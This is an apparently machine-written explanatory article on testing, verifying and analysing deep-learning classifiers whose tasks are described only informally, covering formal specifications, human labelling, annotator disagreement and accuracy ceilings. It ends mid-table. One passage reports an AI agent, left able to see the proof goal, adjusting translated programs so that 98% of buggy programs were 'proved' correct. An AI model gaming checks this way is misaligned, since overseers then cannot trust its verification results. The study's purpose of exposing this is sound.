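# Testing, verifying and analysing deep learning classifiers whose task is described only informally

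## What it takes to test, verify or analyse a classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Mathematically, it is a function h from a set of inputs to a set of labels. Most classifiers for text and images are deep neural networks, whose behaviour comes from numbers tuned on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

An online shop runs a classifier that marks each customer review positive or negative, and a wildlife charity runs one that names the animal in a photograph. Staff can explain either task to a new employee in a few words, such as "say whether this review is positive". This is an informal task description, meaning one that a person can apply but a computer cannot check. To find out whether a classifier does its job, the staff can test it, try to prove properties of it, or look inside it to work out how it arrives at its labels.

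### Layers, weights and training

A neural network operates on numbers. A photograph already consists of numbers, which give each pixel's brightness in red, green and blue. Software converts a review to numbers by splitting the text into words or word fragments and replacing each with an embedding, a list of numbers the network uses to represent it.

The numbers then pass through a stack of layers in turn. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as taking weighted sums of its incoming numbers, adding a constant to each and applying a simple, fixed function to the results. This is written f(Ax + b), where x is the input, A is the table of weights, b is the list of constants and f is the function. A common choice for f is ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The last layer produces a score for every label, and the classifier outputs the label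 with the highest score.

A training program runs the network on examples that people have labelled and gradually adjusts the weights so that the right labels score higher. Nobody chooses an individual weight, and a network can have millions of them or far more.

By 2026 a developer can also skip training a network on labelled reviews and instead send each review to a general language model with a written instruction. Which route gives better labels depends on the task. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (Kuzman Pungeršek, Rupnik and colleagues, 2025) compared nine instructed models with a network trained on 13,000 sentences labelled for sentiment. On parliamentary speeches, only two of the nine consistently did worse than the trained network, although the instructed models ran more slowly and cost more. *Do We Still Need Fine Tuning?* (2026) found that trained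 networks did better on Turkish text with three sentiment labels. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tested both routes on ten collections of social-media posts labelled with four emotions. The best instructed systems averaged about one point (on a 100-point scale) below networks trained on the same collection, but on single collections either route could score higher by as much as 22 points.

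In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues corrected the labels of 31,250 test photographs. The best network trained for the task scored 90.0% on them, and GPT-4o, a general model from 2024, scored 82.4%. Newer general models may well have closed some of that gap. General models sometimes answered with a name that was not on the list of permitted names, so Kisel and colleagues had to add a rule that mapped each such answer to the nearest permitted one. With a general model, then, the function h includes the model, the instruction and the mapping rule, and a change to any of them can change the labels it assigns.

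### Testing, formal verification and analysis

Testing means running the classifier on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with a standard. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, describe its aim as detecting differences between existing and required behaviour. The tester therefore needs some way to decide whether an output is correct. Software engineers call this a test oracle, a term that Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace to William Howden's work in 1978. A formal specification or an older version of the program can serve as the oracle. If no automatic oracle is adequate, a person has to judge. An oracle only has to judge the outputs it is given, so a person can mark one review as positive without having a rule that covers all reviews.

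Formal verification means proving that the classifier satisfies a formal specification for every input in a stated set. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) defines a formal specification as a precise mathematical statement of what the system should do. The specification therefore has to determine the right answer in advance, even for inputs nobody has looked at. Goodfellow and Papernot use "verification" more loosely in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, to mean any compelling argument that a system will not misbehave under a very broad range of circumstances. A proof is the strictest argument of that kind.

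Analysis means working out from the weights what a network computes and why. The explanation must be short enough for a person to follow and accurate enough to predict the network's outputs.

### A sorting program under all three checks

A program that sorts numbers in ascending order is a useful comparison because it passes all three checks. The *Insertion Sort* chapter of Software Foundations, an online textbook on program proofs, gives one in about ten lines. The program sets the first number aside, sorts the rest in the same way, and then goes through the sorted numbers in order until it finds where to insert the one it set aside.

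The formal specification has two conditions, and both must hold for every list:

- the output is in order, so that no number is larger than the one after it;
- the output is a permutation of the input, meaning the same items in a possibly different arrangement.

Both conditions are needed, because a program that always returned an empty list would meet the ordering condition, and one that returned its input unchanged would meet the permutation condition.

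We can test a sorting program by running it on 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, 5 and checking that it returns 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9. A few lines of code can check that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, including repeats, so a computer can generate random lists and check the results unattended.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. An empty list is already sorted. Suppose the program correctly sorts every list of length n. Given a list of length n + 1, it first sorts all the numbers except the first, which it does correctly by assumption. It then inserts the first number at its proper place, which keeps the list sorted and adds only that number. The program therefore correctly sorts lists of any length. To analyse the program, a programmer can read its ten lines and see why they work.

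Sorting routines in everyday use are longer, and their proofs are much harder. In *Verifying OpenJDK’s Sort Method for Generic Collections*, de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017) tried to prove the correctness of TimSort, the standard sorting routine of Java, Python and Android. De Gouw and de Boer say it runs on billions of devices. The proof failed because TimSort had a bug.

TimSort records the lengths of the stretches it has already sorted, and it relies on each length being greater than the sum of the next two. The code restored this rule only near the end of the record. Given the lengths 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30, it merged 25 with 20 and stopped at 120, 80, 45 and 30, although 120 is less than 80 plus 45. The program set aside memory assuming that the rule always held, so enough violations would make it crash. De Gouw and colleagues built a list of 67,108,864 items that crashed the Java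 version. An earlier repair, prompted by a bug report, had not fixed the underlying fault.

They then proved that a corrected version of TimSort always finishes without crashing, but not that its output is in order or a permutation of the input. Schmitt and Ulbrich, in *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, proved the other sorting routine in Java's standard library correct. These proofs took a great deal of work (the TimSort proof alone needed over two million inference steps), but no one had to argue about what "sorted" means.

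Even for sorting, nobody can prove that a specification is the right one, as an earlier edition of the textbook chapter, Princeton University's *Insertion Sort*, points out. The chapter gives a second definition of "sorted" and leaves the proof that the two definitions agree as an exercise. That proof raises confidence in the specification but doesn't show that it is right. With sorting, the difference between what people want and what the formula states is small enough to check by eye.

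### The review classifier under the same checks

Now suppose the shop's classifier is given the review "The battery died within a week, but customer service was wonderful" and outputs "positive". A few lines of code can't check whether that is right. A program that could would itself be a review classifier, and its answers would need checking too. A person has to read the review and decide, which takes time and money, and a second person may decide differently. Testing is still possible, because the oracle only has to judge one review at a time. In practice, testers gather held-out labels, which are human answers for examples that weren't used to train or tune the classifier. Companies often buy these labels from labelling firms.

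Formal verification runs into trouble earlier, at the specification. The counterpart of the sorting specification would be that h(x) = c(x) for every review x, where c(x) is the correct label. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) defines correctness this way and adds that the true function is usually unknown. The formula is incomplete as a formal specification because c has no definition that a computer could evaluate, whereas "in order" can be defined by comparing numbers. Bollig similarly notes that writing down when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need a neural network.

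Some narrower properties, such as local robustness, do not involve c. A classifier is locally robust at a given input if it predicts the same label for all inputs within a stated distance of that input. Every term in this definition is mathematically defined, so a proof can be attempted. However, local robustness does not imply that the labels are correct, since a classifier that labelled every photograph "dog" would be perfectly robust.

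Analysis is difficult for a different reason: the shop may have every weight, but the weights don't make clear what the network computes. Bollig shows that this problem arises even in very small networks, using two examples that each take two numbers, pass them through three ReLU units and output a weighted sum of the results. In one network, the weights are all 1, −1 or 0, and a little algebra reduces it to ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂, which is the larger of the two inputs.

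The other network has the same layout, but with weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97. It gives 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, 9.026 for 4 and 9, and 92.79 for 4 and 93. Anyone who saw only those three results would conclude that it also returns approximately the larger number. But for −5 and −3, all three units output zero, leaving only a constant of 0.07 instead of the correct −3. A patient reader can find this error by hand in a network with about a dozen weights, but a working image classifier has millions.

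### Average-case and every-input guarantees

That small network is a fair approximation on the three positive pairs but badly wrong on a negative one. Whether it is good enough depends on which inputs it will receive and whether the user needs it to be right usually or always.

An average-case guarantee concerns inputs drawn from some distribution D, such as the stream of reviews that customers actually write. Zhang and colleagues define correctness this way, as the probability that the classifier's label matches the true one:

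E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], with x drawn from D.

Testers estimate a classifier's accuracy, the probability that it labels a randomly drawn input correctly, by the share of a test sample that it labels correctly. An every-input guarantee is a claim that a property holds for every input x in a given set. It involves no probability, so one counterexample refutes it.

Suppose the review classifier is right on 97% of the shop's reviews. That figure doesn't show which reviews it gets wrong. The errors could be scattered at random, or they could include every sarcastic review. The figure is also specific to D, so it may no longer apply if the shop starts selling in another country and the mix of reviews changes, even if the classifier stays the same. A guarantee for every input in a set still holds after such a change, as long as the new inputs are in that set.

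The difference between testing and verification matters more when there are attackers, because they choose their inputs. Goodfellow and Papernot observed that a test that finds n failures shows that at least n inputs fail, whereas a defender wants to know that at most n do. They considered testing on naturally occurring inputs sufficient for traditional applications and asked for verification where security is at stake. That division seems reasonable, because a random sample can support an estimate of how often the classifier fails on the distribution the sample came from, but it gives no such assurance about inputs that an attacker has searched for.

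A proof, like a test, can be about a classifier's average performance as well as its behaviour on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes a small model with 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its average performance over the whole set. This method is infeasible for photographs, because the number of possible colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels per colour, has more than 360,000 digits.

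A proof can also cover one part of a system while another has to be measured. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) reports on small trained components, used with three language models, that answer yes-or-no questions from a set of statements about people. Tests on sets of up to a thousand could not show that a component was right at every size. Proofs showed this for the components from all 23 successful training runs, provided that the statements never loop back on themselves and each question concerns two different people. The same checks rejected a component that had answered all 3,000 random test cases correctly when left to run until it settled. It gave wrong answers on chains of only four statements when stopped at the step where the system reads its answer. The proofs take the component's input bits as given, so the researchers had to measure how accurately the language model turns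 its text into those bits.

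## Trying to write the task as a formal specification

To prove the review classifier correct, the shop would need a formula for c(x), the correct label of review x. A programmer might start with a list of words, since a review full of "great" and "wonderful" usually comes from a happy customer.

### A word-list rule for reviews

The programmer writes two lists. One contains words such as "good", "great", "better" and "wonderful", and the other contains words such as "bad", "broken", "died" and "useless". Let p(x) be the number of words in review x that are on the positive list, and n(x) the number on the negative list. The proposed specification is:

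c(x) = positive if p(x) > n(x), and negative otherwise.

This is a valid formal specification. A computer can evaluate it on any review, and someone could try to prove that a network follows it. But the staff run into problems when they try it on reviews.

"This kettle is not good" has one positive word and no negative ones, so the program labels it positive. The programmer adds a rule that a listed word counts for the opposite side if "not" is among the three words before it. This corrects the error, but the program now labels "I have not had a better kettle" negative, although the customer is very pleased. An exception for "better" would fix that review but make the program label "This is not a better kettle than my old one" positive.

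Sarcasm is even harder to specify. "Great, a battery that lasts two whole days" is praise in a review of a phone and a complaint in a review of a smoke alarm. No rule that uses only the words of the review can get both right, however long it is. If the programmer added the product's name to the input, the formula would have to include how long a battery should last in every product the shop sells.

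In the review about the dead battery and the wonderful customer service, "died" and "wonderful" cancel out, and the rule returns "negative" only because the programmer happened to write > and not ≥. The rule was clearly wrong with the kettles, but two sensible employees may disagree about this review, so changing the rule for ties would mean deciding what the shop wants.

Each time, a person found the fault by reading the review and disagreeing with the rule. The formula never served as the standard.

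### A definition of "dog" over pixel values

A 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph consists of 150,528 numbers. A specification of "dog" would be a condition on those numbers that holds for photographs of dogs and no others. Unlike a word, a single pixel doesn't mean anything on its own, since a brown pixel can be part of a dog or a sofa.

Defining a dog by its parts, such as fur and a muzzle, would require defining each part in terms of pixels. The definition could also exclude a dog behind a fence if only one ear is visible.

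A specification could also define a photograph as showing a dog if all its pixel values are close to those of a photograph that people have labelled "dog". This definition is formal, and verification researchers often use it. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* shows that it covers little, even for small images of handwritten digits. A new image of a "1" can be further from the nearest training image than a slightly altered image that the network misclassifies. The regions around the training images therefore have to stay small, and in that study they covered none of the test images.

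It is also unclear which inputs the definition should cover. Most combinations of 150,528 numbers look like static and need no label, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that there is usually no precise mathematical definition of a realistic input.

Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues make a similar point in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). They write that the main difficulty with image classification is that such tasks "do not have a formal specification in the usual sense", because the ideal is to match the labels a person would assign. They therefore try to prove a form of local robustness around a single photograph. They rely on human judgement only in assuming that a person would see the same thing throughout the region the user has chosen.

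Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes humans from other objects. They suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole car instead. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a specification "very hard, if not impossible" for a task that mimics human perception, and give an example of the alternative. For an automatic braking system, they write:

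G [AV moving ⇒ dist(x_AV, x_env) > Δ]

G means "at all times", so the formula requires the vehicle to stay more than a distance Δ from any obstacle whenever it is moving. This works because engineers can measure a distance without asking anyone what the camera image shows. The shop could require that every dissatisfied customer get a reply within a day, but this would not avoid the problem, because "dissatisfied" is as hard to define as "negative".

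### Whether a specification is impossible or only missing

One argument is that nobody knows a formula that picks out the right inputs. *Formal verification of neural networks?* (Leucker, 2020) attributes the popularity of machine learning to the absence of a formal specification. The word list supports this, but failed attempts don't show that no formula exists. A trained network is an exact formula over pixels, and a good one agrees with people most of the time. Someone may yet find a formula that agrees with people in every clear case.

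Another argument is that the specification would already be the classifier. Bollig suggests this by remarking that anyone who could define "dog" would probably not need a network. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* says that specifying the task over inputs is no easier than programming a solution. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which developers use machine learning because they can't write the definition, but then need the definition to verify the result.

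A specification can be much easier to state than to compute. *Scientific notations for the digital era* (2016) gives the example of sorting, where the definition of a sorted list is enough to test a result but not to produce one. Mathematics can also express things that a program can't simply run. *Hints and Principles for Computer System Design* (2020) gives the example "There exists a path through this network such that". Software engineers have long argued about whether specifications should be executable. In *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* (1992), Fuchs defended executable specifications against Hayes and Jones, who had objected that they restrict what a specification can express.

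Classifiers are a special case because they have few possible outputs. Suppose a computer could run a test φ(x, y) to decide whether label y is correct for input x. To classify a review, a program could run φ(x, positive) and φ(x, negative) and return a label that passes. Any such test gives a classifier that needs only one run of the test per label. Trying every possible output is impractical for sorting, because 20 different numbers can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. So Bollig's point does hold for any classifier specification that a computer can evaluate quickly.

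The argument does not hold for a definition that a computer can't evaluate in practice, such as "there exists a scene containing a dog that this camera would record as this photograph". No program could search through all scenes, so the charity would still need its network. The definition would also need a mathematical account of dogs and cameras. Even a specification that was itself a classifier might be too slow for daily use, and then a proof that a fast network always agreed with it would be valuable. The argument explains why developers rarely have a specification, but it doesn't make verification pointless when they do.

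The remaining argument is that the standard is human judgement, which is vague and varies from person to person. The word "dog" has no sharp boundary (for example, a wolf cross, or a fox in front of a poster of a dog), and people who label the same examples sometimes disagree. A specification could handle vagueness by allowing either label in borderline cases, but it would then need a formula for which cases are borderline, and that is no easier to write.

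Even if people disagree about a label, the charity could define c(x) as the label that most of a hundred named volunteers would choose. Staff could test a classifier against this definition by asking the volunteers, but a proof would need a mathematical description of how the volunteers see.

This last argument seems the strongest because it would hold even if someone wrote a formal definition of "dog". The charity would still have to try the definition on photographs and compare the results with people's answers, which is how it tests the network now.

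### Requirements about the world and specifications at the interface

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system has to achieve before anyone builds it, have a way of locating the gap. Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, applies a formula named after Zave and Jackson to classifiers:

D, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, which concerns the world outside the machine. S is the specification, which may refer only to what crosses the machine's interface. D is a set of assumptions about the world. D, S ⊢ R means that R follows from D and S together.

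The wildlife charity requires the label to name the animal that stood in front of the camera. But the classifier only receives pixels and returns a label, so S can only relate pixels to labels. D has to supply the rest, including what each animal looks like and how the camera records it in poor light. With a sorting program, the numbers are already inside the computer, so R and S are almost the same.

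Berry's example is a classifier that finds stop signs in images. He sees no way to write a formal mathematical specification for it, so for S he uses measures of performance and the levels that its users would accept. Suppose 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign. If the classifier returns 400 images and 190 of them contain a stop sign, it has found 95% of the images with signs, but only 47.5% of the images it returned contain one.

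Berry considers this acceptable if people check the returned images before using them to train another system, because they have to look at only 400 images instead of 1,000. In a self-driving car, the same classifier would cause unnecessary stops and risk rear-end collisions. The specification therefore has to state what the classifier is for, and people have to use observation rather than proof to determine whether the classifier meets it.

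### Test data as the specification

Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, make the more concrete proposal that the test data serve as the requirements specification. The developer and the customer agree on the data at the start of the project, after describing the conditions in which the system will operate. In their example, 40% of the images come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights.

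Each condition also has a table of required performance. On fine days, the network must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles, and on fine nights 85% of each. The charity could set similar requirements for night-time photographs and rare species. This is better than dividing whatever data is available, because both sides must say where they expect to use the classifier.

But test data specify the right answer only for the inputs they contain. A program that stored every test photograph with its label, and answered "fox" to anything else, would meet the specification. Held-out labels guard against this, but any estimate of accuracy on other photographs still depends on how someone chose the test photographs, which we can't tell from the photographs alone.

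The percentages leave a gap too. If the network may miss 10% of pedestrians on fine days, they could all be people in wheelchairs.

Kuwajima and colleagues acknowledge that engineers still need a way to decide when test data are complete. One catalogue of computer vision hazards already had 1,469 entries, and the possible combinations of conditions soon become too many to manage. They add that robustness needs a separate check because test data can't measure it.

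### Labelling guides and prompts

The shop could instead write better instructions, such as a thirty-page labelling guide with entries like "If the product failed, label the review negative even if the customer praises the service". That entry settles how to label the review about the dead battery, and employees who follow it will probably agree more often. But they still have to judge whether the product failed and whether the customer is praising anything, and the sarcastic battery review is no easier to label. More entries would leave less to judgement, but they would also be written in ordinary language.

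In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) makes the same objection to tools that organise AI programming around written requirements. These tools make the requirements easier to trace but leave them "informal and uncheckable". His example of an ambiguous instruction is "given a list of integers, remove duplicates". For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that appears more than once, which gives 1, 3, 4. Two lines of code can state the second meaning exactly, because a computer can count how often a number appears, but nobody has an equivalent definition of "positive".

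Using the guide as a prompt for a general language model does not show whether the labels match what customers mean. A prompt may look more formal than a guide because a computer acts on it, and the shop could fix the model and its settings, send it the guide and a review, and define the label it returns as correct. By that definition, the model would never make a mistake, even if its labels differed from what customers mean.

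A prompt is therefore still an informal task description, and the shop has to test how the model applies it.

### Proof search needs a statement to prove

Computer-checked proofs have become so powerful that a strong enough prover might seem able to verify a classifier too. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

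They could do this so quickly partly because a formal statement of the hypothesis already existed. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had reported one as part of work on Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, and experts had vetted the library's version. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement, and several programs checked the proof, so nobody had to read its 17 million lines to know what it proved.

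The comparison matters because a formal statement can easily be wrong. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, although it would reject any attempted proof.

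The post also covers 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code. For around 38 of them, the code does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper.

A Lean expert can usually catch such a mismatch by reading the formal statement beside the original one, though this sometimes takes a lot of work. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential code, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked its definitions of one important family of groups. Mathematicians still have an exact definition to check the code against, whereas the shop has only people's judgements of what counts as a "positive review". Even if a prover established that the shop's network always follows the word-list rule, the shop would not know whether its reviews had the right labels.

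### Translating intentions into formal statements

Researchers are also using AI to write the formal statements. Lahiri says the main obstacle is that only the user can decide whether a specification is correct. He describes a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, with no repeats. Expert reviewers rated it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. An automatic check against test examples revealed this flaw.

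Another system, TiCoder, looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%.

Lahiri's *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) tests an AI agent that translates a Python program, the property to prove and the assumptions about permitted inputs into a language with its own verifier. The test set had 206 short programs, half of them with known bugs. The system reached a verdict on 128, and 92% of those verdicts were right. Most of the wrong verdicts came from mistaken assumptions about which inputs the program had to handle.

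The system translated each program in separate stages and hid the goal from the agent during translation, so that the agent couldn't adjust the program to suit the proof. Without those stages, the agent "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the buggy ones. The verifier checked these proofs, but a proof about a mistranslated program doesn't establish that the original is correct.

These programs had a median length of seven lines, and a formula could express what each was supposed to do. If the shop used TiCoder's method on its reviews, it would see the reviews on which its candidate rules disagreed and mark each one positive or negative. After a few thousand answers, it would have a useful set of labelled reviews but still no formula for c(x).

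## Collecting human labels to test against

Even without a formula, the shop can test its classifier against labelled reviews. How much the shop learns from the test depends on which reviews it picks, what instructions it writes, who does the labelling and how it handles disagreement.

### Choosing the inputs

The shop should draw reviews at random from those the classifier will handle. Staff have to decide which months, countries and products to include, and what to do with reviews that are blank or off-topic. A bad choice often shows up as inputs that fit none of the labels. In *Do we still need Human Annotators?* (2025), researchers labelled 4,000 sentences from airline reviews by their sentiment about particular aspects of the service. They dropped 1,909 sentences that expressed no such sentiment, and 61 that software had split in the wrong place. A research dataset can leave these sentences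 out, but the shop's classifier has to label whatever arrives. If many reviews are neither positive nor negative, the test set should include them, and the shop may need a third label.

Testers sometimes pick inputs that existing classifiers get wrong, hoping to make the test harder. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how this affects label quality in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Its 50,000 validation images are the usual test set. All 66 classifiers in one group got the same 1,892 images wrong. Of those with a definite answer, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole set. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object, as a hard test requires. If the charity built its test set from its classifier's failures, it might mostly collect its own labelling mistakes.

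### Writing instructions and choosing annotators

The wording of a labelling guide can greatly change the labels. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts from a political science study, using instructions based on the published article. Their agreement score was about 0.27. After they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, the score rose to 0.64 on the same texts, although reading the texts a second time may have helped too.

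The score is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one label is rare. If two people each call 95% of reviews positive at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Nakamura and colleagues agreed on 90% of texts in one labelling task but scored only 0.37, while in another they agreed on 88% and scored 0.73. James advises researchers to also report confidence intervals and examine the pattern of disagreement (*Counting on Consensus*, 2026).

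It is hard to write a complete labelling guide in advance. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven annotators, whom they trained themselves, relabel all of ImageNet's validation images. They expected to be able to write reliable guidelines from ImageNet's known problems, but the annotators kept finding new cases, such as whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The original rule was to mark every visible object, which made the labels depend on how hard each person looked for tiny ones, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first viewing. Such changes can make earlier labels out of date, and the team is now checking the images a second time. The shop could save money by labelling a small batch and revising its guide before paying for the full set.

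Annotators also need to know the subject. One photograph in ImageNet had the label "Saharan horned viper", but Volkov and colleagues traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah and relabelled the snake a sidewinder. The two species look almost identical to non-experts, so untrained annotators could all give the same wrong answer, and high agreement would not expose the mistake. The charity needs an expert to check at least some of its labels.

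### Collecting and combining several judgements

The shop should ask several people to label each review without seeing one another's answers, because a single judgement per review can't show where people disagree. In the airline study, a second annotator instead reviewed the first one's labels and proposed changes to 115 of the 4,000 sentences. The first annotator accepted 79 of these. The two discussed the other 36 and kept the original label for 25, chose the second annotator's label for nine and agreed on a new one for two. This method takes little work and can catch slips, but an annotator who has already seen a label may be less likely to think of a different one.

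It also helps to have some annotators label the same items twice. If someone changes their answer the second time, their original disagreement with other annotators may not reflect a settled difference of opinion. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) found that people agreed with their own earlier labels more than with other people's in all but one of its datasets. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that language researchers very rarely report how often annotators agree with their own earlier labels.

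The simplest way to combine the answers is a majority vote, which removes many random slips but not mistakes that most annotators share. The shop should keep the individual answers too, because the combined label doesn't show whether the vote was three to none or two to one.

Finally, someone should audit the labels. During labelling, Volkov and colleagues gave several annotators the same images as a hidden check. Once the labels are complete, staff can review the cases where the classifier's answer differs from the label, since these contain a high share of labelling mistakes. However, this review misses every wrong label that the classifier agrees with. If the task has only two possible labels, each correction also changes the label to the classifier's answer, which raises its score. An audit should therefore include a random sample of all the labels.

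### Mistaken labels and real disagreement

Some disputed labels are mistakes, and others belong to items that people read differently. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked labels in ten test sets, including one of 25,000 IMDB film reviews. They used a classifier to flag 1,310 reviews with suspicious labels and showed each to five online workers. For 725 reviews, or 2.9% of the test set, fewer than three workers supported the given label.

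A majority chose the opposite label in only 173 of those cases. The other 552 reviews had no majority for either label. So about 0.7% of the labels were clearly wrong and another 2.2% were open to dispute. The shop should correct the clearly wrong labels. It should mark the disputed ones as ambiguous and report results with and without them, because "correcting" them would replace one defensible answer with another.

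Asking more people does not always settle a dispute. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) examines ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another. In one pair, the first sentence is "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" and the second says that some of them are very unhelpful. Of the 100 people, 25 said the first implies the second, 26 said the first contradicts the second, and 49 chose neither. ChaosNLI deliberately includes items that had already divided a smaller group, so such splits are more common there than in ordinary text. Choi also describes VariErr, which uses a second round of checking to separate annotators' errors from real differences in interpretation.

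### The best achievable accuracy

Disagreement limits how often any classifier can match people. Let pᵢ(y) be the share of annotators who would choose label y for item i. If we score the classifier against one annotator drawn at random, its best strategy is to give the most popular label. It will still be wrong whenever the annotator chose something else, so the lowest achievable error on that item is:

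eᵢ = 1 − max pᵢ(y), taking the maximum over all labels y.

Suppose 70% of the reviews are clear, and 95% of annotators agree on the label for each of them. On each of the remaining reviews, only 60% agree. A classifier's expected accuracy against the labels of a randomly drawn annotator is then at most 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845.

Scoring against a majority vote gives a different ceiling. With three annotators, the vote goes to the more popular label 99.3% of the time on the clear reviews and 64.8% of the time on the others, which raises the ceiling to 88.9%. It keeps rising as more people vote:

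| Annotators per review | Best expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 88.9% |
| 5 | 90.4% |
| 101 | about 99% |

These figures assume that annotators answer independently. The reviews are no clearer in the last row than in the first, and two in five people would still reject the majority label on the difficult ones. A classifier's accuracy therefore means little unless the shop also reports how many people labelled each review and how it combined their answers.

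### Agreement between annotators is not the ceiling

A classifier can agree with annotators more often than they agree with one another. Many researchers have nevertheless treated the annotators' agreement rate as the upper limit for a classifier, and *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* took the view that it approximates one. In the example above, two randomly drawn annotators agree on 90.5% of the clear reviews and 52% of the others, or about 79% overall. The best classifier matches an annotator 84.5% of the time, because it can give the more popular answer every time, while each annotator sometimes gives the less popular one.

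*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) uses simulations to show that a classifier can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. In one simulation, a simple classifier was trained on 1,000 labels from two simulated annotators who often answered inconsistently. On new items, the annotators agreed with each other at an average F1 of 0.58 (F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false positives), while the classifier agreed with them at 0.67. When other simulations hid some of the information that the annotators used, the classifier's score could fall below the annotators' agreement with each other. The paper also cites earlier work that found 20 real systems that had scored above the agreement between their annotators.

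### How much error is unavoidable in GoEmotions

The formula for eᵢ uses the true shares, which a few annotators per item estimate poorly. For example, if 60% of people would call a review positive, three annotators will all agree 28% of the time and otherwise split two to one, so the largest share will average 0.76. The estimated best error will then average 0.24, while the true figure is 0.40.

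Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied how much this matters in GoEmotions, a set of 57,828 online comments that annotators labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral". Each comment has 3.41 annotators on average. In the main analysis, which groups the labels into seven classes, a representative public classifier disagreed with a randomly drawn annotator 38.8% of the time. To avoid using the same answers twice, Inoshita used some of each comment's annotators to estimate the unavoidable error and the others to score the classifier.

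The estimated share of the classifier's error that was unavoidable depended heavily on the method. The most cautious method, which was also meant to remove the annotators' own mistakes, put it at 38%, which would leave the classifier a great deal of room to improve. Using the observed shares without correction gave about 52%. Methods that correct for the small number of annotators gave between 90% and 103%, which would leave almost no room to improve. A figure above 100% is impossible, because the classifier would have to make fewer errors than the minimum, and Inoshita treats it as a warning that something is wrong with the estimate.

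Inoshita concludes that at least about 33% of the classifier's error is irreducible, which means a third of its errors, not a third of all comments. This is the only conclusion Inoshita accepts, because it held under the most cautious method in every setting tested. That method also found substantial irreducible error in tests on offensive language and irony. In simulations where the true value was known, the cautious estimate fell below it, which supports treating the 33% as a minimum.

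The limit applies to classifiers that see only the text and are scored against labels from the same kind of annotators. A better network could reduce the rest of the error but not the part due to this limit. Different labels or clearer instructions could change the limit.

### Label errors in ImageNet and sentiment test sets

Relabelling studies have found very different error rates, partly because they count errors differently. For sentiment, *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025) rechecked 120 social-media posts labelled for their attitude to a topic and judged 28 of the labels wrong. The table also gives older figures for reviews and more recent ones for images.

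| Test set | Labels judged wrong | How the researchers checked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5.8% | Five workers judged each label that software had flagged | Northcutt and colleagues |
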